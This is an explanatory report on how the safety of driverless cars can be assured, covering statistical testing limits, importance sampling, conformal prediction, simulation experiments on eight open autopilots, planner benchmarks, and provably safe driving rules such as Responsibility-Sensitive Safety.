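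Suppose a company wants to claim at most one death per 100 million miles, and its engineering goal is a hundred times stricter. Before testing, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the system meets the goal. For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior consistent with that confidence puts 90 per cent probability exactly at the goal and 10 per cent at a rate just worse than the claim. The odds that the claim is true therefore start at 9 to 1, and each mile without a death raises them slightly. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, this takes about 75 million miles, a quarter of the 300 million that the simple rule requires.

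The amount of testing needed depends on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 297 million miles, almost the same as without a prior, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs about 520 million. Even with 90 per cent initial confidence, testing a single unit to the aviation target would still take about 86,000 years.

Engineers therefore need good grounds for their initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that runtime assurance could provide them, because engineers can verify a simple monitor and fallback by conventional methods. Records of similar systems would help engineers quantify that confidence, by showing how many of the systems that passed the same checks turned out to have no dangerous faults. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that engineers do not collect such records,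 even of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

A car's surroundings also change, and testers would like to keep some of the evidence from earlier miles when they do. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the conservative method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor must state a level of confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car. In the paper's example, this is 90 per cent, and adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones.

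With these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. After 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter ones raises confidence in the modest claim of at most one failure per thousand scenarios from 84 to 90 per cent, and further winter driving adds very little. The choice of 90 per cent is also a judgement, because rarer rain does not show how well the car copes with low summer sun. The method assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for future work. This is the larger gap in practice, because carmakers send out updates far more often than they can repeat a test of hundreds of millions of miles.

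### Making rare dangers common

Most test miles teach engineers little because nothing dangerous happens in them. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each result by the event's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that in real traffic the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of 10,000, and testers make it brake that way in half their simulated encounters. Each resulting crash then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 20 crashes, all after violent braking, the estimated risk is 20 × 1/5,000 ÷ 10,000, or four crashes in ten million ordinary encounters. Testers who waited for violent braking to occur naturally would need about 50 million encounters to see 20 crashes, 5,000 times as many.

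The correction is accurate only if the testers' figures for real traffic are accurate. If drivers actually brake violently in one encounter out of 2,000, the estimate is five times too low, and extra simulation will not correct it. The test must also include every kind of event that can cause a crash, so this statistical method has the same problem of incomplete hazard lists. If the traffic model omits mattresses falling from lorries, the estimate leaves out all the crashes they would cause.

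Choosing which events to make more common in simulation is hard when a crash depends on several vehicles over many seconds. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used a method that adjusts the choice as results arrive. In a motorway scenario, it was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reported a much larger gain in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the vehicles around the car under test to drive mostly as people do, but occasionally to make an adversarial move at the right moment, such as cutting in front of the car. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for good results, but nearly every moment of driving is harmless and gives the software nothing to learn from. The team therefore removed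 the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then weighted the test results by how likely each move was in natural driving.

Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounding it with simulated vehicles. They reported that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. If the same speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles, between 110,000 and 11 million miles would be enough. This estimate is optimistic because the speed-up applies to crashes within a particular model of traffic. The test also leaves out failures of perception when the software receives the simulated vehicles as data rather than through its cameras.

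Large amounts of simulation have the same weakness. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, exceeding the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to estimate a death rate precisely. But nobody could estimate a death rate from those miles without knowing how faithfully they reproduced real driving. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that confidence then depends on the test equipment and the program that judges each result. Testers must also avoid staging dangers that no car could escape. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) finds this fault in most tests built around critical situations.

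### A guarantee for one learned component

The methods described so far estimate how often a whole system fails. Engineers can also attach a statistical guarantee to a single learned component. A popular way to do this is conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, which works with any trained network, however opaque.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers run it on 999 images that they did not use for training, each with a measured true distance, and rank its errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 1.2 metres, they report every new estimate as plus or minus 1.2 metres. Before the next image arrives, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest and falling within that range.

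The guarantee holds however the network works, provided that the new image is exchangeable with the old ones. This means that every ordering of the images is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled pack. The guarantee is an average over all images. If a tenth of the images come from night driving, the range could be right 99 per cent of the time by day and only 59 per cent at night, and still be right 95 per cent of the time overall.

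An error rate of 5 per cent is far too high for safety. A car that completes 36,000 decision cycles an hour would have about 1,800 estimates outside the range every hour, probably in clusters, since successive images of the same pedestrian are alike. Engineers can choose a lower rate, but the amount of data limits how low it can be, as it does in failure-free testing. An error rate of one in a billion requires about a billion measured images, because with fewer, no error is extreme enough to set the range.

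The guarantee no longer holds when the new images stop resembling the old ones. Fog, a new city or a different camera can cause larger errors than the engineers measured. A software update also ends the guarantee, because the 999 errors were measured on the old network. After an update, engineers can run the new network on the stored images and calculate a new range, which is much cheaper than repeating a road test.

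Changes in surroundings are harder to handle. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions, but engineers must know how much more common those conditions have become. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead widens the range after errors and narrows it after successes. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change, but the method needs the correct answer soon after each estimate, and the errors it learns from are ones the car has already made.

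### Proofs and the assumptions behind them

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody will ever test. For example, engineers can prove that a car will stop in time if it detects a pedestrian at least 40 metres away, travels below a certain speed and brakes with a certain force. The proof holds for every combination of speed and distance within those limits, and it doesn't rely on a failure rate estimated from a sample of tests.

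But the proof is about a model of the car, and the real road may be icy or the measured distance may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini explain that other engineers allow for such differences with a safety margin, for example by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software rarely has an equivalent, because a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks no more demanding. They add that people and proof tools make mistakes, and that someone who finds an error in a proof still doesn't know whether the system is dangerous or perfectly sound.

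Engineers can use a proof and a statistical guarantee together. Suppose they prove that the car stops in time whenever its distance error is below 1.2 metres. They then need data only on how often the error exceeds 1.2 metres and how often the proof's other assumptions fail. Littlewood and Strigini recommend cautiously counting every violated assumption as a system failure. Engineers can then put an upper limit on the failure rate without testing all the traffic situations that the proof covers.

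The upper limit may still be much too high, for example if the error rate is 5 per cent. Adding a radar to check the camera should lower the limit, but engineers would have to show that heavy rain does not make both fail, and they would again need enough data to measure how often the two fail together. They can make this task easier when they design the system. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practicable only for systems designed for it, with few interacting parts to include in the reliability analysis.

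### What the limits imply for the four claims

The limits of testing support the claim that learning alone fails, but only for some safety targets. A rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, is about 270 deaths per billion hours. Large fleets can test a learned driver against that standard, given time and a public willing to share the risk. They cannot test it against the aviation target, which allows about 270 times fewer failures. Whether driverless cars should have to match human drivers or aircraft is not a statistical question, and the case against learning alone depends partly on which standard society chooses.

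Hand-written software faces the same limit, since Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about conventional programs. Aviation authorities responded by certifying software on the quality of its development, without a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that this is weaker than proving the software meets the requirement. Still, conventional software can be certified this way because inspectors can examine its requirements and design. A trained network offers much less to examine, so its makers depend more heavily on tests, which cannot show that the target has been met.

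The evidence more directly supports the claim that combining data-based methods with systems engineering can work, at least for checking systems. A verified monitor justifies the initial confidence that shortens a road test. Trained traffic finds crashes far faster than ordinary driving does, although its designers still need an explicit account of natural traffic to weight the results. The proof about stopping distances is useful only with data on how often its assumptions hold.

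None of this shows that a new theory is needed. No new foundation can change the rule of 3/*n*, because the rule follows from the definition of a constant failure rate. A foundation could help by showing how much evidence still applies after a software update, which existing methods cannot yet determine for driverless cars. However, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues expect to address updates by extending their existing statistics. Engineers would also need to share data to supply the missing records of how often verified systems later fail, but that does not require a new science.

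## Simulation experiments on driving software

Engineers can test driving software in simulated situations that leave little room for error, rather than wait for difficult situations to arise on the road. Even one failure in such a test is informative if the car could have avoided it, though the test doesn't measure how often the software would fail in ordinary traffic.

In three studies, Sifakis and three computer scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Changwen Li, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang, tested eight autopilots, the programs that drive autonomous vehicles. Outsiders can download and run all eight. Every autopilot failed in situations that a competent driver could have handled, and most were so inconsistent that passing one test was poor evidence that they would pass the next. The experiments bear directly on the case for autonomics, but Sifakis, who helped run them, is one of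 its three proponents.

### Building a test that a car can pass

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the three studies, reduces each encounter to three vehicles. The car under test approaches a stretch of road where it could hit an arriving car that has priority, and it must either wait or go. A third car stands still on the far side, in the path of the car under test.

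To decide whether the car can safely go, the testers need to know how quickly it can brake and accelerate. In one example, a car running Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, approaches a yield sign at 5 metres per second. By the team's figures it needs 6.1 metres to stop, so they start it that far from the junction, the last point at which it can still stop and wait. Accelerating as hard as Apollo allows, it clears the 24-metre shared area about 3.8 seconds after the start. In that time, an arriving car at the speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour covers 84 metres. The car under test leaves the shared area at about 11 metres per second and then needs roughly 20 metres to stop behind the stationary car.

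The autopilot can therefore cross safely if the arriving car is at least 84 metres away and the stationary car is at least 20 metres beyond the junction. If either is closer, the autopilot can wait. Because it always has a safe option, any failure is due to the autopilot. The test is as hard as it can fairly be, because the arriving car is driving at the speed limit and the car ahead is stationary.

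The team used this plan for four kinds of test: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights. They varied the starting speed from 0 to 20 metres per second and the other cars' distances from 0 to 320 metres. They began with steps of 40 metres and used finer steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. At the traffic lights, the signal turned yellow as the test began and stayed yellow for three seconds, then all the lights were red for two seconds.

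A car failed if it collided, its software crashed, or it stopped halfway and blocked the road. At junctions it also failed if it was in the critical area at the same time as another vehicle, stopped in that area, entered on red, or was still there when the cross street's light turned green. Waiting when there was plenty of room to go counted as safe, but the team recorded it as poor performance.

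### What four autopilots did in 2024

The 2024 study covered Apollo, Autoware (another open-source project) and the built-in drivers of two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. In 14,506 tests, Li and colleagues recorded 3,962 failures, or 27 per cent. The autopilots failed half the tests at yield signs, 35 per cent at traffic lights, 21 per cent in lane changes and 17 per cent in merges.

These failures vary greatly in seriousness. They include 1,405 collisions and 1,678 violations of the junction rules. The remaining 879 all occurred during lane changes by Apollo. Its software crashed in 667 of them and left the car blocking the road in the other 212. The simulators' built-in drivers, which mainly supply background traffic for testing other software, account for 1,198 of the collisions. Apollo collided 23 times in 4,654 tests.

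The team deliberately ran most tests near the point where a car switches from waiting to going, so the percentages are not accident rates. Similar tests may also trigger the same fault, so Apollo's 667 crashes could come from a few programming errors.

All eight of Apollo's collisions while merging happened when it started from rest with the arriving car 90 metres away and at least 90 metres of clear road ahead. Apollo waited when the arriving car was 85 metres away and merged safely when it was 95 metres away. At 90 metres, Apollo hesitated and then pulled out as the other car reached the merge point. A tester who chose distances at random would probably miss such a narrow dangerous range.

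The paper's data only weakly support its conclusion that designers should use traditional methods for an autopilot's decisions and limit AI to perception. The four autopilots already make their driving decisions mostly with hand-written code, and the simulator gave them the positions of other vehicles directly, so faulty perception cannot explain the failures. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the anomalies may result from sloppy design. If so, the experiment is evidence for using existing methods better rather than evidence that they are inadequate.

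### Passing by luck and failing unfairly

A year later, in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues examined what makes a test result credible. Their example is a car that merges onto a main road and never reacts to anything.

Suppose this car and an arriving car both travel at a constant speed *v*, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. A car that starts *x* metres away is inside this zone from time (*x* − 5)/*v* to time (*x* + 5)/*v*. The two periods overlap only if the starting distances differ by 10 metres or less. Suppose also that one car starts 100 metres away and the other is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 200 metres away. They can then collide in only one test out of ten, so an autopilot that ignores other traffic would pass the other nine.

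Li and colleagues call such a pass a false acceptance. In another of their examples, a car approaches a green light from a distance and at a speed that let it drive through without slowing down. Testers cannot tell from this whether the car detected the light. The remedy is to count only tests that the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

A false rejection is the opposite error, in which a car fails a test that no car could have passed. It is common where testers use scripted vehicles to create danger, because the script can make a vehicle swerve into the car's path or ignore a red light. The 2025 paper collects counts from several earlier studies:

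- In one set of tests, where the scripted vehicles started at random and kept a constant speed, they were responsible for all 1,109 accidents.
- With a tool called AV-Fuzzer, they caused 151 of 192 accidents.
- With another tool, DriveFuzz, they caused 10 of 31.

Yuqi Huai and colleagues designed DoppelTest, a test generator published in 2023, to avoid this fault. Every vehicle in a DoppelTest scenario runs the autopilot under test and starts from rest, so none follows a script that makes it drive badly. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. But Li and colleagues report that only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that had no bearing on what the car should do. The 3,962 failures of 2024 may also overstate the number of distinct problems, because the team did not sort them by cause in this way.

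Public rankings can contain both errors. The CARLA Leaderboard scores autopilots on long simulated routes, combining different types of failure into a single number. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran four learned autopilots on the Leaderboard and in their own shorter tests, and found large discrepancies. The car under test was not to blame for 25 of the 104 accidents that the Leaderboard detected, and the Leaderboard missed hazards that the shorter tests revealed. Developers who train software to score well on such a ranking may therefore be improving the wrong behaviour.

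### When an easier test is not easier

Testers assume that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it meets this assumption. They consider one test harder than another if every safe way of driving through the harder test would also be safe in the easier one, but not the reverse. Moving the arriving car further away makes a test easier in this sense, because every way of driving that was safe before is still safe.

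Testers would have much less work if the autopilot were rational. In the yield-sign example, a rational autopilot that crosses safely with the arriving car at 84 metres and the stationary car at 20 metres would also cross safely whenever those distances are greater, so one test would cover infinitely many cases. Testers can't make this inference about an irrational autopilot, because its result applies only to the distances tested.

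Apollo behaved irrationally when it approached a merge at 15 metres per second. It went ahead safely when the arriving car was 65 to 85 metres away, but mostly waited when that car was 90 to 150 metres away, even though there was more room. This happened because of how the two cars interacted, as the arriving car was also running an autopilot. When the arriving car had enough distance, it moved sideways within its lane and drove past. When it was closer, it had no time to do this, so it stopped and let Apollo in.

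The 2025 paper adds the four learned autopilots, InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive, to the four from 2024. These research systems from the early 2020s use trained networks to turn sensor data into driving, and LMDrive also includes a language model. The table gives the percentage of tests that each autopilot failed. The first figure covers failures near the switch from waiting to going, and any figure after a plus sign covers failures in tests easier than one the autopilot had passed.

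| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lane | Yield signs | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8 | 29.4 + 3.9 | 55.4 | 27.9 |
| Autoware | 18.0 | Never changes lane | 38.8 | 16.7 |
| CARLA driver | 9.0 | 17.5; never changes lane at higher speeds | 47.5 | Never crosses from some speeds |
| LGSVL driver | 31.5 | 10.5 | 58.1 | Fails every test |
| InterFuser | 5.1 + 1.7 | 12.5 + 3.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
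| MILE | 9.5 | Never changes lane | 60.3 | 16.0 + 7.3 |
| TransFuser | 6.8 + 4.2 | Never changes lane | 71.5 | Never crosses |
| LMDrive | 2.5 + 4.9 | Never changes lane | Fails or takes the wrong route | Fails or takes the wrong route |

One figure in the table differs from the published one. The 2025 paper reports that Autoware failed 61.2 per cent of tests at yield signs, but the 2024 counts show that it passed 61.2 per cent and failed 38.8 per cent. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about LMDrive at yield signs, since its table lists safety failures from both starting states and its text from only one. These errors do not change the overall findings, but they make small differences between autopilots unreliable.

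Five of the eight autopilots were irrational, meaning that they failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. The five were the four learned systems and Apollo, one of the modular systems, which divide the work between separate components. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7 per cent of its merging tests. Li and colleagues consider irrational failures more dangerous than failures at the switch, because they can happen where nobody expects them. They think designers could at least in theory build rationality into a conventional autopilot, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it in an end-to-end system.

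LMDrive merged successfully in front of an arriving car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should have made no difference, because LMDrive had already shown that it could merge ahead of the first.

The results still do not show that learned driving is worse. In merges, the learned systems failed 7 to 11 per cent of tests in total, while the modular ones failed from under 1 to over 31 per cent. The learned systems did worse at yield signs. They also had a harder task, because they had to find the other cars from simulated sensor data, while the modular systems received exact positions. Some of their irrational failures may therefore be perception errors. All four are small research systems, so their results are weak evidence against the view that learning will succeed with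 enough data and computing power.

Rationality is also different from safety. An autopilot that sometimes waits for no reason is irrational, yet it may never hurt anyone, and human drivers are probably irrational in this sense too. However, an irrational autopilot lacks testability, because its makers cannot predict from a few hard tests how it will behave in the rest.

### Starting halfway through

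The other property, determinacy, means that an autopilot started partway through a manoeuvre completes it in the same way as if it had started from the beginning. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second, passes through 15, 10 and 5, and stops safely before an obstacle. If its autopilot is determinate, this test also covers starting from each of those speeds at the corresponding distances from the obstacle. The autopilot may still choose freely between manoeuvres, provided that it is consistent once it has chosen.

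Apollo is not determinate, because the same speed and distance from an obstacle can lead to a safe stop in one case and a collision in another. When the car brakes from 20 metres per second, it needs 50 metres to stop, and once it has slowed to 15 metres per second, it stops within the remaining 20.4 metres. But when a test starts the car at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 20.4 metres away.

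The inconsistency arises because Apollo applies its brakes gradually, taking about a second and a half to reach full deceleration. A car that has slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second is already braking fully, while a car that starts the test at 15 is not braking. The inconsistency therefore depends partly on how the testers describe the car's state. If they recorded its current deceleration as well as its position and speed, they could tell the two cases apart, and much of the problem might disappear. They would also need more tests, because they would have another quantity to vary.

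The problem does not arise when a car brakes at a constant rate *b*, because its speed after *x* metres is then given by *v*′² = *v*² − 2*bx*. Braking for 10 metres and then another 20 leaves it at the same speed as braking for 30, wherever the test begins. Of the eight autopilots, only the LGSVL driver braked consistently.

None of the eight accelerated consistently. In one test, the CARLA driver started 11 metres from the critical zone at 5 metres per second, with an arriving car 27.6 metres away. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. It accelerated through the junction and stopped safely behind the car in front. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly the situation at 2.7 metres, the driver accelerated less and collided with the arriving car.

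### Why coverage depends on both

Software engineers measure test coverage by, for example, the percentage of a program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is useful because each test represents a group of similar cases. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a finite number of tests can cover only a negligible share of the possibilities unless each result also holds for similar situations. Rationality allows testers to extend a result to easier situations, and determinacy allows them to extend it to later moments in the same manoeuvre. Without these properties, testers can count the situations the car has met but cannot tell what fraction of its behaviour they represent.

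The 2025 paper also shows how testers could calculate coverage if an autopilot had both properties, provided that a faster start never means a shorter stopping distance, a longer crossing time or a lower final speed. Testers choose a few starting speeds, such as 5, 10 and 15 metres per second. For any speed between 10 and 15, they use the gap to the arriving car required at 10, because a slower car takes longer to cross, and the stopping room required at 15, because a faster car needs more of it. A crossing with both margins is possible from every speed in between. The margins are slightly larger than necessary, so some feasible situations remain uncovered. Coverage is the share of feasible situations that meet both margins, and adding more starting speeds brings it closer to 100 per cent.

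This partly addresses one of the difficulties that led Harel and colleagues to call for a new foundation, the lack of a good measure of coverage. But it relies on inequalities, worst-case reasoning and elementary mechanics. Li and colleagues say that designers can make braking and acceleration determinate by calculating each new state from the previous one, as control engineers usually do. Their work therefore gives some support to both sides, because it identifies properties that testers had assumed without checking but supplies them mainly by extending existing engineering.

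The method also covers only the four manoeuvres. Engineers need a proof that a route made up of safe manoeuvres is itself safe before they can conclude that a car which handles these four will drive safely on a whole journey. For that proof, the team relies on a separate theorem about designs intended to be safe by construction (discussed in a later section). The theorem depends on assumptions about how the autopilot behaves, and these experiments suggest that current autopilots often violate such assumptions.

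### Rule-based, learned and hybrid planners

The eight autopilots differ in too many ways to show whether rules, learning or a combination plans best. Researchers can compare planners more directly on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving in four cities. Every planner receives the same list of surrounding objects. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car, so its early mistakes affect the situations it faces later. In an open-loop test, it only proposes a path, which the testers compare with the one the human driver took.

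*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the mostly rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. At each step, the planner combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to generate 15 candidate paths along the lane. It simulates each path and chooses the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. The rules alone scored about 92 out of 100 in closed-loop tests with traffic that reacted to the car. The team's purely learned planner scored about 54 in the same tests, although it predicted human paths much better than the rules did in open-loop tests.

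The winning entry was formally a hybrid of rules and learning, because a small network adjusted the later part of each path. The adjustment hardly changed the closed-loop score, since the car always replanned before it reached that part, but it doubled the open-loop score from about 42 to 84. The victory was therefore evidence for explicit rules and against judging planners by how well they imitate people, but it provided little evidence about the value of combining rules with learning.

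By 2025, learned planners had almost caught up. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. In simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, it scored about 83 alone and 93 when a rule-based step refined its output. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.6 for a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation and had no such step. The hybrid still had the highest of these scores, but by only two or three points, and newer planners may have changed the order.

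These scores support the claim that a combination can work and weaken the claim that learning alone fails. But an average of 93 is weak evidence of safety, because a planner can score well on nearly every scenario and still fail in a narrow range like the one where Apollo failed. None of these papers tests its planner for rationality or determinacy.

### How far the results reach

The central studies concern open research software, and two of the autopilots are only the programs that drive the traffic in simulators. A company that runs driverless taxis spends far more on testing and repair. Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that industrial autopilots are more trustworthy and reply that their results match observations from real roads. They cite an article about self-driving cars and AI risks, which cannot show that commercial software has the same faults. Running the same tests on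 a commercial autopilot would show whether it does, but outsiders cannot run them without the company's cooperation.

The team also altered some of the software to make results repeatable. Autoware and Apollo can respond differently to the same situation, depending on how fast their components happen to run. The researchers changed Autoware's scheduling, switched off an Apollo option that lets tasks run in parallel, and fixed the random settings of the other two autopilots. They could not have compared tests without these changes, but the changes also limited each autopilot to one of its possible behaviours. Some of the autopilots also assume acceleration or braking that a real car could not achieve, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits the value of their results.

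The tests leave out pedestrians, bad weather, mechanical faults and drivers who break the rules. The failures are more serious because they happened in such simple conditions. An autopilot that passed every test would still not have been tested on most of the difficulties of open-road driving.

Because Sifakis took part in the work, confirmation from other researchers would be useful. The team published its simulator, maps and configured autopilots, so others can repeat the 2024 experiments. The team thanks two Huawei employees for an independent contribution to the results but does not describe what they did. The 2025 paper cites earlier tests by other groups, including Rupak Majumdar and colleagues, as evidence that autopilots are often irrational. The individual findings about Apollo's braking need less confirmation, because they follow from limits on braking that anyone can check.

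Simulation is also the most studied way to test robots in general, and its realism is a common concern. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on testing robots. Of the 59 that focused on the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with the real world. Friction, flexible materials and sensor noise are hard to simulate realistically. They matter more for a robot that picks up dishes in a restaurant, the review's example, than for a car that keeps its distance from other cars.

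The idea of rationality applies easily to other machines. A restaurant robot that stops for a person one metre away should also stop for a person two metres away. Finding the hardest fair test is more difficult, because Li and colleagues derive it from speed limits and rules of priority, and diners moving between tables have neither. Drones raise the same problem. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens*, an early design for a drone-testing tool, that the standard languages for describing test scenarios suit road traffic better than flight, where gusts of wind and lost satellite signals disturb the machine. To set a drone the equivalent of the 84-metre gap, testers would first have to decide how strong a gust it must survive.

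## Working designs that combine models with learned components

Testing a finished autopilot can reveal mistakes but cannot show that none are left. So some engineers try to rule out certain mistakes in advance by surrounding learned components with parts they can analyse. Their designs are the most direct evidence on whether models and learning can work together.

### A following distance with a proof

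In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They accept that no car can avoid every accident, since a car surrounded by others can't escape if one swerves into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

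They turn common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. The simplest formula is for one car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car goes on accelerating until it responds and only then starts to brake. The smallest safe gap between them is

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>f</sub>

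or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and afterwards brakes by at least *b*<sub>r</sub>. The front car brakes by at most *b*<sub>f</sub>.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the response time is half a second. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time and can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres during the response time and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

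A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts from a safe situation. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must respond within ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of the minimum gap, it can't hit the front car in that time. Either way, it is back in a safe situation, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. In heavier traffic, the car works out the response required for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, so the calculation takes little compute however many cars are nearby.

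The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula, and small changes to them make a large difference:

| Assumption changed, with the rest as above | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The response time is one second | 56.5 m |
| The rear car can count on only 3 m/s² of braking | 58.8 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the front car brakes harder than the rule allows for, the proof no longer applies. For example, a car that runs into a fallen load may stop faster than its brakes could stop it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could cover this case by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but they say traffic would then not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values because doing so means trading off safety against useful driving.

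The formula also assumes that the gap and the speeds are known, but a learned perception system has to estimate them. Suppose the system overestimates distances by 10 per cent, an accuracy that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call feasible for distant objects. It measures a true gap of 36.7 metres as 40.4 metres, so the car starts to respond 3.7 metres too late. If the car in front brakes as hard as the rule allows for, the rear car hits it at about 5.4 metres per second, or 20 kilometres per hour. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 per cent, they can restore the guarantee by having the car keep a measured gap of 44.4 metres. Extra distance does not help if the system fails to detect the car in front.

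The support for these rules is mathematical. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates some of them as formal models, with separate safety theorems for two cars driving in the same direction and two driving towards each other in one lane. Such theorems confirm that the rules follow from their assumptions, but they don't show how often those assumptions fail in real traffic.

Responsibility is also a narrower standard than safety. Under the rules, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision. A fleet could obey the rules perfectly and still injure more people than the public would accept.

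### An autopilot built from separate manoeuvres

A proof about following distance covers only one of the thousands of situations in a journey. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) set out to prove that a car is safe on any journey if it is safe in each of a few types of situation. They sort every situation a car meets into three types: driving along a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. Each type has its own control policy, with variants for lane changes, yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops.

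The policies for merging and crossing have two phases. In the caution phase, the car approaches slowly enough to stop before the critical area. It enters the progress phase, and goes, only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign, the condition is

*V* × *t* + *B*(*V*) ≤ *d*

where *d* is the distance of the arriving car from the critical area, *V* is the speed limit on its road, *t* is the time the waiting car needs to get clear, and *B*(*V*) is the distance the arriving car needs to stop from speed *V*. If the limit is 20 metres per second, the manoeuvre takes four seconds and the arriving car brakes at 4 m/s², it must be at least 80 + 50 = 130 metres away.

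Bozga and Sifakis's condition is more cautious than the simulation tests by Li and colleagues, in which Apollo could fairly cross at a yield sign if the arriving car was 84 metres away. At the same braking rate, the condition would add about 62 metres to that gap. Bozga and Sifakis need the extra distance because their proof gives each car a free space, a stretch of its route in which it can always stop, and no two free spaces may overlap. The arriving car's free space extends a full braking distance ahead of it, so the waiting car has to keep out of that stretch as well.

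The proof is by induction. If every car can stop within its own free space and no free spaces overlap, no cars collide during the next time step. The policies also ensure that the same conditions hold at the end of the step, so traffic that starts in a safe state stays free of collisions and keeps to the traffic rules.

This holds for any number of cars on any map that meets the assumptions. A year earlier, Sifakis and Harel had judged such proofs infeasible, partly because of undecidability. Bozga and Sifakis avoid that obstacle by choosing a design whose safety follows from checks on each car and its nearest neighbours. The result weakens the case that classical methods fail in principle.

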